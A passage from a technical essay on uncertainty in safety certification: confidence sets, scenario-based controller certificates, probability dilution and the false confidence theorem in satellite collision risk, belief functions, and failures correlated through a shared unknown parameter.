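Here $R$ limits the size of the noise, and $K$ and $\bar\lambda$ come from the inputs and the settings of the regression. The number $B$ is an upper limit on the norm of $f$, which roughly measures how large and wiggly $f$ is. Gaussian process regression is a Bayesian method, but in this theorem $f$ is fixed and the regression is used only to compute $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

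They tested this as a coverage claim requires, by fixing a true function and repeatedly generating new data for it, with 10,000 data sets for each of 50 functions. When the regression used the right smoothness setting, the band contained the whole function every time, even at $\delta = 10\%$, so the bound was conservative. They then generated functions that varied over shorter distances than the regression assumed. Two of the 50 functions left the band more often than allowed at $\delta = 10\%$, and 13 did at $\delta = 0.01\%$. When they generated such functions by a different, more common method, they found no excess violations. Coverage has to hold for every possible true function, so a test on a convenient selection of functions can easily miss those for which it fails.

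The distillation example set $B$ to twice the true norm, which an engineer would not know outside a simulation. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) call relying on $B$ a severe limitation. They know of no way to derive it from what engineers usually know, and in their experiments, setting it too low led to significant safety violations. They also point out that implementations of a popular method for tuning controllers safely tend to replace $\beta_f$ with a constant such as 2, which voids the guarantee. Their alternative assumes bounded noise and a known limit on the slope of $f$, which an engineer can sometimes get from physics.

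Newer bounds have made the sets smaller without removing this assumption. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) separates uncertainty due to noise from uncertainty due to unexplored inputs, and allows correlated and heavier-tailed noise. In a simulated safe-control task with plenty of data, its bound let the controller find a safe command from more starting points than two earlier bounds did, and at lower cost. The method still requires $B$, and the paper lists a wrong value of $B$ among the method's limitations.

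Data can sometimes show that an assumption about the noise is wrong. In *Beyond Bounded Noise*, Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues (2026) study systems whose next state is a known function of the current state and command, multiplied by unknown parameters, plus noise. They build a set of every parameter value for which the leftover noise would have a plausible overall size. If the noise is larger than the engineer assumed, the set becomes empty once there is enough data. When they simulated an oscillator with noise 10% larger than assumed, their set became empty, while a rival method kept producing sets that contained the true parameters 93% of the time instead of the promised 95%. With 100 simulated data sets, that gap could be chance, but the rival method gave no sign that the noise assumption was wrong. If the noise is smaller than assumed, the new set still covers the true parameters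 but may never shrink to a point.

If every noise term has a hard limit, $\delta$ can be zero. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) describes this older approach, in which the engineer analyses every system that could have produced the data, so the true system is certain to be among them.

### Two kinds of 95%

A small example shows how a confidence set differs from a belief. Suppose the prior for $\theta^*$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and one reading $y$ has normal noise with variance 1. The posterior is normal with mean $y/2$ and variance $1/2$. The central 95% of it, called a credible interval, is

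$$\frac{y}{2} \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt 2} \approx \frac{y}{2} \pm 1.39 .$$

The confidence interval is $y \pm 1.96$, which is about 40% longer. To find the coverage of the credible interval, hold $\theta^*$ fixed and let only the noise vary. The interval contains $\theta^*$ when $|y - 2\theta^*| \le 2.77$. Since $y - 2\theta^*$ is normal with mean $-\theta^*$ and variance 1, the coverage is

$$\Phi(2.77+\theta^*) - \Phi(-2.77+\theta^*),$$

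where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

| True value $\theta^*$ | Coverage of the credible interval | Coverage of the confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 95% |
| 1 | 96% | 95% |
| 2 | 78% | 95% |
| 3 | 41% | 95% |
| 4 | 11% | 95% |

The credible interval covers the truth exactly 95% of the time when averaged over the prior. The prior gives values beyond ±4 a probability of only about one in 16,000, so the poor coverage there hardly affects the average. But if an engineer's one machine has $\theta^* = 4$, the interval will miss in 89% of the data sets that machine can produce, because the prior pulls the estimate halfway to zero.

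A 95% credible interval is therefore a good choice for someone who trusts the prior, and it is shorter. Someone who must show that a method works whatever the truth is, as a regulator might, has reason to insist on the last column.

### The Bayesian reply

The operator has one data set and wants to know about the set $C(D)$ computed from it. Once the data are in, the confidence level is not the probability that this particular set contains $\theta^*$. In an extreme case from Brändle and colleagues, the 95% set can be empty for an unlucky data set, even when the noise assumption is right. An empty set certainly doesn't contain $\theta^*$, although the rule that produced it still has 95% coverage.

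In the normal example, suppose a fleet's parameters follow the prior and one unit gives a reading of 4. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.04 to 5.96. Among units with that reading, the true values are normal with mean 2 and variance 1/2, so only about 48% of them lie in the interval. A reading that large comes more often from a moderate value with a large error than from an extreme value measured accurately. A frequentist can agree with the Bayesian here and use the fleet's distribution, because it describes how the parameters actually vary across the fleet.

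The same gap appears in certificates for controllers. The owner with the gauge refuses the controller whenever the interval touches the bad band. On the machine with $\theta^* = 0.5005$, the owner accepts it 4% of the time, within the promised 5%, but every acceptance is wrong because the controller always fails on this machine. In a fleet with parameters spread evenly between 0 and 1, only about 4 in 100,000 accepted units would fail. The 5% limits how often the rule accepts a bad controller. To find the probability that an accepted controller will fail, the owner also needs to know how common bad machines are, from either a prior or a fleet frequency.

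So the confidence level, like $V$, does not answer the operator's question. Its one advantage over $V$ is that the procedure's error rate is evaluated at the true parameter. An engineer who chooses the rule before seeing any data can therefore limit the chance of issuing a bad controller for this machine, without having to judge where $\theta^*$ lies.

### Drawing scenarios inside the set

The second step of the route requires a controller that works throughout the confidence set $C(D)$. This worst-case problem is often as hard as the one that led engineers to random sampling. A tempting shortcut is to draw scenarios from inside the set. *Sequential learning and control* (2023) suggests something similar for two constants that its design method needs. Because the analytic bounds on these constants can be too cautious, an appendix estimates them from parameter values drawn from a normal distribution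 centred on an initial estimate.

The engineer must again choose $P$ to sample from the confidence set, because the set alone does not give a probability distribution over the systems in it.

A 95% set and a certificate of $V \le 1\%$ inside it do not guarantee a failure probability of at most 6%, the sum of 5% and 1%, when the system is fixed. Suppose the controller's bad band is shrunk to a width of 0.00001, still around 0.5005, and $\theta^*$ is 0.5005. The gauge gives an interval about 0.02 wide, and the engineer accepts the controller if it passes on all of 688 uniform draws from that interval. The draws miss the band about 70% of the time when the interval contains it, and always when it doesn't. The engineer therefore accepts a controller that always fails on this machine for about 72% of data sets. The sum of 6% would be justified if, within the set, $\theta^*$ were one more draw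 from $P$.

A smaller set is still useful if the engineer knows a limit on the slope, because a small violation volume inside the set then bounds the worst violation there. For the robot arm whose vibration changes by at most 20 mm per unit of $\theta$, a 1% certificate on an interval 0.02 wide limits the excess vibration to 0.004 mm. In this case the engineer may add $\delta$ and the confidence parameter $\beta$, because both limit how often a procedure goes wrong. The chance that either procedure goes wrong is at most $\delta + \beta$.

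The norm limit $B$ can also depend on a choice of $P$. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) estimate $B$ by generating 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements and using a scenario theorem to choose a norm that few such functions exceed. For this to bound the true function's norm, that norm must be another draw from the same distribution. The researchers acknowledge that the true function is fixed in the frequentist setting, that their random functions impose a prior on it, and that they are "essentially" in the Bayesian setting. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low for two, or 1%, compared with the 10% they allowed. Those functions were random combinations of the same building blocks as the generated ones, so the test is weak evidence about other kinds of function.

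### Scenarios recorded on the real system

The difficulty disappears when the scenarios come from the system itself and the random quantity actually varies from run to run. In *Data-driven Abstractions for Verification of Deterministic Systems*, Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo (2023) start an unknown deterministic system from randomly drawn states and record what it does. The equations of motion, including any $\theta^*$, are the same in every run, so the method needs no distribution over possible systems. $V$ is the share of random starts from which this particular system misbehaves.

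An engineer can use the recordings to build a simplified model called an abstraction. The engineer divides the system's states into regions and records only the sequence of regions that each run visits. Each short sequence observed, say of three regions, becomes one state of the abstraction. One such state can lead to another if the last two regions of the first are the first two regions of the second, so *abc* can lead to *bcd* but not to *acd*. The engineer can then check the finite abstraction for dangerous behaviour. The scenario theorem bounds the probability that a new run, from a new random start, contains a short sequence that no earlier run contained. The bound is tighter when a few of the recorded runs together contain every short sequence observed.

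Such a guarantee applies to runs of the recorded length. Coppola and colleagues illustrate this with a system whose state $x$ lies between 0 and 1. At each step, $x$ halves if it is above a threshold $\lambda$, and otherwise jumps to $(x+1)/2$. Let $\lambda = 0.001$, let the starting state be uniform, and suppose the jump is a violation. If an engineer records a single step from each start, each recording has a 0.1% chance of containing a jump. As with the bad band of width 0.001, a test of 688 recordings misses the jump about half the time, and the engineer then correctly certifies that a single step from a new random start will violate the specification with probability at most 1%. But repeated halving brings every start below the threshold, so every run of eleven steps contains a jump. After one step, $x$ no longer has the uniform distribution from which the engineer drew the starts, so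 the certificate does not cover later steps. Coppola and colleagues record longer runs for this reason. They also extend their guarantees to runs of unlimited length, which requires a bound on the chance that some possible short sequence has never appeared.

The distribution of starting states also matters. Researchers usually assume it is uniform because that is convenient in simulation. If a plant nearly always starts cold, the violation frequency under uniform starts still describes the plant, but it is not the failure rate its operator will see. The operator can correct this by recording ordinary start-ups, but recordings cannot supply a distribution for $\theta^*$, because it is fixed.

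*DARSY* (2026) presents a reusable software tool that builds abstractions from sampled transitions of systems that are themselves random. If a gust sometimes pushes a drone off course, repeated trials from the same state with the same command produce different outcomes, and their frequencies estimate how that drone behaves in that wind. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) gives one method of this kind. The method combines noisy observations with a limit on how fast the dynamics change between neighbouring states, and produces a Markov decision process whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within intervals. A strategy computed for the worst values in those intervals carries a guarantee for the original system.

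The 2025 method also works when the engineer has only a black-box simulator. The recorded frequencies then describe the simulator, and if the engineer had to guess the machine's friction to build the simulator, not knowing the fixed $\theta^*$ is again a problem.

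## Whether ignorance can lower the reported risk

An engineer who has to guess a machine's friction may sample from a wide range to be safe. A wider range is more cautious in a fully robust design, because the controller has to work at more values, but it can be less cautious in a scenario certificate. The controller that fails only when $\theta$ is between 0.500 and 0.501 shows this if we change only the range from which the engineer samples.

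| $P$ uniform on | $V$ | Chance that 688 draws show no failure |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 10] | 0.01% | 93% |
| [0, 1] | 0.1% | 50% |
| [0.495, 0.505] | 10% | practically 0 |
| [0.5002, 0.5008] | 100% | 0 |

All four ranges contain 0.5005. If $\theta^*$ has that value, the machine always fails, yet the engineer who knows least has a 93% chance of certifying $V \le 1\%$, while the engineer who knows most has no chance of doing so. This is called probability dilution: the computed failure probability falls as knowledge of the system gets worse. The total probability is always 1, so spreading it over a wider range puts less of it in the band.

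Dilution depends on the shape of the violation set. If a controller fails whenever $\theta$ exceeds 0.5, $V$ is 50% on [0, 1] and 95% on [0, 10], so ignorance makes that controller look worse. Dilution occurs when the violation set stays the same size while the range grows around it.

### Satellites on a collision course

Aerospace researchers have known about dilution since the early 2000s, because it affects the standard way of deciding whether a satellite should move to avoid another object. It also affects asteroid forecasts, and *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (Carpenter, Davison and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 2024 YR4. In such cases the computed impact probability is small at first, rises as observations accumulate, and often falls again when they become precise enough.

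Tracking data give an estimate $m$ of the distance by which two satellites will miss each other, with an error of standard deviation $s$. The satellites collide if the true distance is less than $r$, their combined radius. Operators put a normal distribution around the estimated position, in the plane perpendicular to the relative motion, and compute how much of it falls inside a circle of radius $r$. The 2025 planning model in *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions* still relies on this calculation. The distribution describes what the operator knows about the paths and amounts to a Bayesian posterior with a flat prior.

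*Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) gives the computed probability of collision when the estimated miss distance is five times the combined radius $r$ and only the error $s$ changes. The probability is 0.2% when $s$ is 1.6 times $r$ and rises to 1.5% at 3.5 times, then falls to 0.12% at 20 times and 0.002% at 160 times.

Even the most alarming data cannot prevent this. If the best estimate is a direct hit, $m = 0$, the computed probability is

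$$1 - e^{-r^2/2s^2},$$

which is 0.5% when $s = 10r$. An operator with tracking data of that quality will always be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites are safe, including when they are about to collide. Balch and colleagues say that ratios above ten are the rule, since satellites measure metres and the errors usually measure hundreds of metres.

One might compensate by raising the alarm at very small probabilities. A NASA group that monitors close approaches treated anything above 0.044% as high risk, and Balch and colleagues calculated how often this threshold would catch a head-on collision. Their result has a short derivation. When $s$ is much larger than $r$, the computed probability is close to

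$$\frac{r^2}{2s^2}\, e^{-m^2/2s^2}.$$

If the true distance is zero and only the tracking errors vary, the exponential factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The operator therefore misses a share of collisions equal to the threshold divided by $r^2/2s^2$. At $s = 10r$ that share is 0.044% over 0.5%, or about 9%, and at $s = 20r$ it is about 35%. Above about $34r$ the operator misses every collision, because no tracking data could raise the computed probability above the threshold. For a combined radius of 5 metres, that limit is an error of about 170 metres.

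Carpenter and colleagues simulated two objects that were certain to collide, with a combined radius of 10 metres and an error of 100 metres. Of 10,000 predictions, 2% gave a collision probability below 1 in 10,000, a common threshold for dismissing an encounter. An operator who assumed that the chance of wrongly dismissing a collision equalled the threshold would underestimate it by a factor of 200.

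Dilution is correct when the paths actually vary. Balch and colleagues imagine a tumbling satellite on a collision course whose thruster fires in a random direction. A stronger random push makes a collision less likely, but recomputing the path from worse data does not change where the satellite goes. The same holds for controllers. If a factory's drives start to vary over [0, 10] instead of [0, 1], fewer of the drives it ships will fall in the bad band.

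### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues trace the problem to the basic rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. Poor data can't justify much belief in a collision, so the rule assigns the remaining belief to "no collision", even though the data don't support that either.

Their theorem covers any method that turns data $D$ into a probability distribution for a fixed unknown $\theta^*$, provided the distribution has a density and the density has a finite peak for almost every data set. Most Bayesian posteriors for continuous parameters qualify. Write $\mathrm{Bel}_D(A)$ for the probability that the method gives to a set $A$. Then for any $\theta^*$, any $\alpha$ and any $p$ between 0 and 1, there is a set $A$ that does *not* contain $\theta^*$ and for which

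$$\mathbb{P}_{\theta^*}\{\mathrm{Bel}_D(A) \ge 1-\alpha\} \ge p .$$

For instance, with $\alpha = 1\%$ and $p = 99\%$, there is a false claim that receives at least 99% belief for at least 99% of data sets.

To prove it, choose $\eta$ so that the peak of the density is below $\eta$ with probability at least $p$. Then take an interval $B$ of length $\alpha/\eta$ that contains $\theta^*$. Whenever the peak is below $\eta$, the probability of $B$ is at most its length times $\eta$, which is $\alpha$. The region outside $B$ therefore has probability at least $1-\alpha$ but does not contain $\theta^*$.

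The satellite studies do not discuss scenario certificates. Applying their results to a controller is an inference, based on the fact that both problems have a fixed unknown, a distribution that describes someone's knowledge of it, and a small set of values at which things go wrong. The proof works on the bad band almost unchanged. Suppose an engineer starts from a flat prior and measures $\theta$ once, with a gauge whose error is normal with standard deviation 0.05. The posterior density never exceeds 8, and the band is 0.001 wide, so $V$ under the posterior is at most 0.8% whatever the gauge shows. An engineer who tests the controller on 100,000 posterior scenarios will almost certainly be able to certify $V \le 1\%$, even on the machine with $\theta^* = 0.5005$, which always fails. The certificate is still true, so $\beta$ does not explain the mismatch.

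With a gauge ten times as precise, $V$ can reach 8%, and on this machine the engineer would fail to get the certificate about 96% of the time. The inference is weaker when $P$ is a range that someone chose, because the theorem is about beliefs computed from data. Without data, we have only the arithmetic of the first table.

### What the remedy costs

Balch and colleagues recommend the Martin–Liu validity criterion, which requires that, for every false claim and every $\alpha$, the probability that a method assigns the claim a belief of $1-\alpha$ or more is at most $\alpha$. Confidence sets meet this criterion if the analyst assigns belief $1-\alpha$ to any claim that holds throughout the set and no belief to other claims. A false claim can hold throughout the set only if the set misses $\theta^*$, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$.

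For satellites, this means drawing an ellipsoid around each estimated position and manoeuvring whenever the two ellipsoids come closer than the combined radius. If each ellipsoid extends to four standard deviations, at most 0.23% of encounters can end in a collision. (Balch's company has developed a proprietary collision-risk algorithm based partly on this research, which the paper declares as a competing interest.)

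To work out what such caution would mean for NASA, Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, counted how many close approaches with diluted probabilities would call for a manoeuvre under three rules. Their data covered about 11,000 close approaches from 2017 and 2018, involving twelve spacecraft. The standard rule requires a manoeuvre when the computed probability exceeds 1 in 10,000. A more cautious rule shrinks the assumed error until the computed probability peaks, and applies the same threshold to the peak. The overlap rule requires a manoeuvre when a 95% ellipse touches the circle of radius $r$.

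| Time left before closest approach | Standard probability | Peak probability | Ellipse overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 59 | 111 | 378 |
| 2 days | 48 | 95 | 364 |
| 1 day | 33 | 75 | 335 |

One day ahead, the overlap rule would require ten times as many manoeuvres as the standard one. Each manoeuvre interrupts the mission and carries its own risks, such as a stuck thruster. Hejduk and colleagues note that about 500,000 pieces of debris larger than a centimetre orbit Earth, of which the catalogue at the time listed about 22,000. Operators launch satellites anyway and accept the danger from objects they cannot track. Hejduk and colleagues see no reason to treat an encounter with a poorly tracked object differently, and recommend that operators take a low probability at face value even when it comes from poor data.

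In the final (2019) version of their paper, Balch and colleagues call this "an ill-advised tolerance to blind risk". They concede that current tracking may not allow an acceptable balance between collisions and manoeuvres, but they object to a measure that does not distinguish ambiguity from confirmed safety.

Hejduk has since co-written the paper by Carpenter and colleagues, which describes false confidence as a real defect of the standard probability. The researchers favour a p-value, which here measures how compatible the tracking data are with a collision. They turned each of 19,317 recorded encounters into one simulated hit and one simulated miss, and compared the two measures. When the misses were close to being hits, the p-value gave fewer missed collisions for the same number of false alarms.

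The p-value also raises many more alarms than the standard probability at a given threshold. *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* (Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulini and colleagues) proves that the standard probability can never exceed the p-value, and compares the two on a NASA dataset of 76,225 real encounters. At a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the p-value flagged all 315 encounters that the standard probability flagged, plus 11,261 more. Raising the p-value's threshold to 10% cut the extra alarms to 5,010 but also removed 79 of the 315. None of the recorded encounters ended in a collision, so the data cannot show which of these alarms mattered.

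### When a low probability is the right belief

Someone who knows only that two cars are somewhere in a large car park should think it unlikely that they are side by side. Hejduk and colleagues use this example to explain dilution. A Bayesian would add that the low probability is reasonable, because the event is rare and nobody has evidence for it.

In the running example, this defence holds up well if $P$ expresses what the engineer believes. Suppose that belief is uniform on [0, 10], so $V = 0.01\%$. As with the owner's gauge, the engineer expects the violation probability after a measurement to average 0.01%, so discarding the measurement would not reduce the expected risk. This is also the correct failure rate for a fleet whose values of $\theta$ are spread evenly over the range. Dilution looks absurd only to someone who already knows that $\theta^*$ is 0.5005.

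The defence fails when an engineer knows that $\theta^*$ is between 0 and 1 but samples from [0, 10] as a precaution. $V$ falls tenfold although the engineer's knowledge hasn't changed. Carpenter and colleagues describe the same habit among suppliers of tracking data, who often want to build in extra conservatism. Stating a larger error then makes the standard probability understate the risk. A range chosen by convention, such as the range of a default uniform distribution, has the same weakness if someone later reads $V$ as a belief.

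Balch and colleagues accept that a Bayesian calculation could control the real collision rate if its prior reflected how crowded the orbits are, but they doubt that anyone will have such a prior soon. Carpenter and colleagues replaced the infinite flat prior with one limited to the region that operators screen for encounters, and found that this usually changed the result very little. For a reactor built to order, there is no population from which to estimate a prior.

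### Weighing losses and buying information

A decision theorist might say that operators should multiply 0.01% by the loss from a collision rather than ask whether it is "safe". *Space Oddity?* (2021), an earlier statistical paper on close approaches, notes that acting at a threshold of 1 in 10,000 implies a ratio of losses. If a manoeuvre removes the danger, the loss from a collision is taken to be 10,000 times the loss from a manoeuvre.

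An owner who stands to lose €1 million by switching on a bad unit can fit a safer controller for €50,000. With $V = 0.1\%$, the expected loss is €1,000, so the owner should switch the unit on. If a failure would cost €1 billion, the expected loss is €1 million, and the owner should pay for the safer controller. A fixed limit of 1% would allow the unit to be switched on in both cases, so using explicit losses is an improvement.

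They do not remove dilution, however, because $V$ also enters the calculation of a measurement's value. At a loss of €1 million, a perfect gauge would cut the expected cost from €1,000 to €50 for an owner with $V = 0.1\%$, so it is worth €950. It is worth €45,000 to an owner with the range [0.495, 0.505] but only €95 to one with the range [0, 10] and $V = 0.01\%$, so by this calculation the owner who knows least about the system should spend the least on measuring it.

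That advice is sensible for an owner whose belief really is uniform on [0, 10], since 9,999 of every 10,000 measurements would find nothing wrong. If the range is only a convention, the same arithmetic gives the owner a reason to skip the measurement that would expose the mistake. Satellite operators are in a better position because new tracking data usually arrive before they have to decide. Balch and colleagues expect prudent navigators to wait for more data before manoeuvring if there is time.

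### Which false claims get high belief

The theorem guarantees only that *some* false claim gets high belief. The proof uses the claim that $\theta^*$ lies outside a tiny interval around its true value, and only someone who knew the true value would think to choose that interval. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, concedes that the existence of such claims is in a sense "obvious", and that this is partly why statisticians have largely not taken the theorem seriously.

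In the running example, though, nobody had to tailor the interval, because the controller's behaviour fixed it at 0.500 to 0.501 before anyone took a measurement. The false claim that gets high belief is the one the engineer wants to certify, that the controller works on this machine.

Martin partly answers the question in his title. For normally distributed data and a flat prior, he proves false confidence in the claim that the true value lies *outside* a convex set when it is on the set's edge. (A convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points. The result doesn't cover sets that consist of everything on one side of a straight boundary.) In a two-dimensional example, every data set gave the false claim more than 60% belief. The problem also arises with sets that aren't small. *An imprecise-probabilistic characterization of frequentist statistical inference* (2021) describes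 a false claim about the ratio of two unknown means that almost always gets belief close to 1.

An interval is convex, so the claim "$\theta^*$ is outside the band" is one of the affected claims. A controller that fails whenever friction exceeds 0.50 is different because its violation set is everything above a single boundary. If the friction is exactly at that boundary, the belief that the controller works is equally likely to take any value between 0% and 100%, so it exceeds 99% only 1% of the time. A worse gauge pushes $V$ towards 50% rather than zero.

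The objection that the theorem concerns irrelevant claims is correct for some controllers but not others, depending on the shape of the violation set. Engineers who use random sampling usually don't know that shape. They can learn something about it from the failures that sampling finds, but a run with no failures doesn't help them tell whether the violation set is empty or a narrow band somewhere inside the range.

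### Keeping ignorance apart from chance

Ignorance can also be represented without probability. In *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, Kutej and Rass (2026) reviewed about 370 publications and found that probabilistic methods still predominate. They consider methods based on evidence theory better suited to epistemic uncertainty, but found that many fields use the alternatives to probability only to a limited extent in practice.

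A probability box consists of two curves that bound the cumulative distribution of $\theta$. The gap between the curves represents ignorance, and the slope of each curve represents variation. Suppose a maker knows that $\theta$ varies normally from drive to drive, with a standard deviation of 0.0005, but knows only that the mean is between 0.4 and 0.6. If the mean is 0.5005, 68% of the drives fall in the bad band. If it is 0.4, practically none do. The maker can therefore say only that the failure rate is between 0 and 68%. (The two curves alone would allow anything up to 100%, because they do not record that the variation is normal.) If the maker knew only that the mean was between 0 and 1, the upper limit would still be 68%, so ignorance about the mean no longer lowers the reported risk.

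The result is less useful for a single machine known only to lie in some range. If the range includes part of the band and part of the safe region, the failure probability can only be bounded between 0 and 100%, whether the band takes up half of the range or a millionth of it. This returns the engineer to the fully robust design, which treats a range with one bad value the same as a range with a thousand.

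Belief functions are an intermediate approach that uses measurements. A belief function measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim. The *plausibility* of a claim is 1 minus the belief in its negation, so it is high when the evidence against the claim is weak. Belief that the system works and belief that it fails may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is ignorance.

One can build such a function from a gauge reading $y$ with normal error of standard deviation $s$. Give each value of $\theta$ the plausibility

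$$\pi(\theta) = 2\,\bigl(1 - \Phi(|y-\theta|/s)\bigr),$$

which is 1 at the reading and falls with distance from it. The plausibility of failure is the largest $\pi(\theta)$ in the bad band, and the belief that the controller works is 1 minus that. If $\theta^*$ is in the band, the plausibility of failure is at least $\pi(\theta^*)$, which is below 5% for only 5% of readings. So the belief that a bad controller works can exceed 95% at most 5% of the time, as the validity criterion requires.

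For a reading of 0.51, this compares with the posterior under a flat prior as follows.

| Gauge error $s$ | Posterior probability of failure | Plausibility of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.005 | 1.3% | 7% |
| 0.01 | 2.5% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 0.8% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 0.08% | 99% |

As the gauge gets worse, the posterior probability rises and then falls, while the plausibility only rises. But a high plausibility does not mean that failure is likely. With the gauge error at 0.05, an owner who demands 95% belief that a unit is good before switching it on must refuse every unit whose reading is within about 0.1 of the band. In a fleet spread evenly between 0 and 1, the owner would refuse about 20% of the units, and one in 200 of those refused would be bad. NASA's operators faced a similar trade-off between false alarms and missed collisions.

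### Whether a distribution can avoid the problem

Some statisticians think the same protection is available without giving up distributions. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, simulated two satellites that only just collide, with a true distance of 1.99 and a combined radius of 2. As the noise increased, the Bayesian probability of a miss rose. The paper's alternative, a confidence distribution, looks like a posterior but has the right coverage by construction. It wrongly gave more than 95% confidence in a miss for only about 5% of data sets.

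Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021), in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, agree that this works for claims of the form "the distance is less than 2", which is what a satellite operator needs. It does not work for every claim. When the true distance was 2, the confidence distribution tended to give high confidence to the false claim that the distance was either below 1.5 or above 2.5. The claim that the controller works also places the true value outside a band, so a method that is good enough for satellites may be unsuitable for this controller.

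*Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) defends the confidence distribution for satellites on technical grounds. The distribution can put a lump of probability on a distance of exactly zero, which violates the false confidence theorem's condition that the density have a finite peak. The paper also criticizes belief functions through what it calls a "null belief theorem", which it presents as the counterpart of false confidence. The gauge example gives some idea of what is lost by using belief functions. At a reading of 0.51 and a gauge error of 0.05, the belief that the controller works is only 14%, even if $\theta^*$ is 0.52 and the controller works perfectly.

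### Belief functions built from scenarios

DeAngelis, Rocchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Constructing Consonant Predictive Beliefs from Data with Scenario Theory*, connect belief functions directly to the scenario approach. They start with independent observations from an unknown distribution and find the smallest box that contains all of them. A few observations lie on the edges of the box and determine its size. A scenario theorem converts the number of these edge observations into a lower bound, with confidence $1-\beta$, on the probability that a new observation will fall inside the box. They then set the edge observations aside, find the smallest box around the rest, and repeat until none are left. This gives nested boxes, each with its own lower bound, and these bounds define a belief function.

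This describes variation cautiously and assumes nothing about the form of the distribution. For drives that a maker pulls from the production line, it would give a defensible belief about the next drive, but that belief concerns another draw from the same distribution, not a fixed $\theta^*$.

Dilution returns if an engineer gives the method simulated draws from a range that someone chose. With many draws from [0, 1], the nest of intervals shrinks towards 0.5, right beside the bad band. Almost every interval in the nest includes the band, so the belief that the next draw is safe is close to zero. With many draws from [0, 10], the nest shrinks towards 5. The largest interval that avoids the band runs from about 0.5 to 9.5, so the belief is close to 90%. Here too the engineer gains confidence by widening the range, because the draws contain no measurement of the machine.

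## Repeated use of one system, and two layers of probability

An operator who plans 100 runs, each with a 1% risk of failure, also needs to know whether each run brings a new draw of $\theta$. If it does, as when every flight meets different gusts, the chance of at least one failure is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. If the operator uses one machine and $\theta^*$ alone decides whether it works, the chance of at least one failure is 1%, but a bad machine fails all 100 times. The expected number of failures is one in both cases.

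Which case is worse depends on how many failures the operator can tolerate. If a single failure would be a disaster, the fixed machine is much safer. An operator with spare parts for four failures is better off with fresh draws, because the chance of needing more than four is 0.3%, against 1% for the fixed machine. One successful trial run also proves that the fixed machine works, whereas with fresh draws the next run still has a 1% risk of failure.

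### How a shared unknown links failures

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen argue that epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent, and that an analyst who mislabels the uncertainty may overlook this. Let $p(\theta)$ be the probability that a run fails when the parameter is $\theta$, and suppose that for a given $\theta$ the runs are independent. Someone who does not know $\theta$ has to average over it. If $m$ is the average of $p(\theta)$, the probability that two runs both fail is

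$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[p(\theta)^2\bigr] = m^2 + \mathrm{Var}\bigl(p(\theta)\bigr).$$

An analyst who assumes independence calculates the probability of two failures as $m^2$, which leaves out the variance. For a machine that either always works or always fails, with $m = 1\%$, the correct probability is 1%, but the analyst gets 0.01%. The first failure is evidence that $\theta^*$ is a bad value, which makes a second failure more likely.

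The probability of $n$ runs without a failure is the average of $(1-p(\theta))^n$. This function curves upwards in $p$, so its average is at least $(1-m)^n$, the value under independence. Assuming independence therefore overstates the chance of at least one failure, although it understates the chance that two given runs both fail.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen illustrate the dependence with systems of several components and with reliability over time. A plant with two pumps is a simple example of the first case. Each pump has a 1% chance of being unable to handle the plant's liquid. If one working pump is enough, assuming independence gives a 0.01% risk of failure. But if the pumps share a design and the doubt is whether that design can handle the liquid, either both work or both fail. The risk is then 1%, and the second pump adds no protection. If the plant needs both pumps, assuming independence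 gives 1.99%, but the correct figure is still 1%.

A fault tree is a diagram that shows how component failures can combine to make a whole system fail. *Uncertainty analysis in fault tree models with dependent basic events* separates "objective" dependence, between the failures themselves, from "state-of-knowledge" dependence, between the estimates of their probabilities. For example, the failures of two pumps are objectively dependent if a flood can stop both. State-of-knowledge dependence arises if an engineer estimates both pumps' failure rates from the same test data, because an error in the data then affects both estimates.

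The paper uses Fréchet bounds, which cover every possible form of dependence between events. For 100 runs with a 1% risk of failure each, the bounds on the chance of at least one failure are 1% and 100%. The fixed machine is at the lower bound. The upper bound would require exactly one of the 100 runs to fail in every possible outcome.

### Buildings that meet many earthquakes

Earthquake engineers have long worked on this problem because one building with fixed but partly unknown properties may face many earthquakes. They often assume that failures follow a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently at a constant rate. Beck, Bose and Rodrigues (2024), in *The Ergodicity Assumption in Performance-Based Engineering*, call a variable "ergodic" if its value changes from one load to the next, like the shaking in each earthquake, and "non-ergodic" if it stays the same for all loads,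 like the strength of the concrete. Averaging over the strength before computing the failure rate violates the assumption that failures are independent.

Suppose a building's failure rate is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.07 a year, depending on its strength, which nobody has measured. Averaging the rates first gives 0.04 a year and a 50-year failure probability of $1 - e^{-2}$, or 86%. Computing the 50-year probability for each rate and then averaging gives 68%. If both rates are 100 times lower, the two methods give 1.98% and 1.97%.

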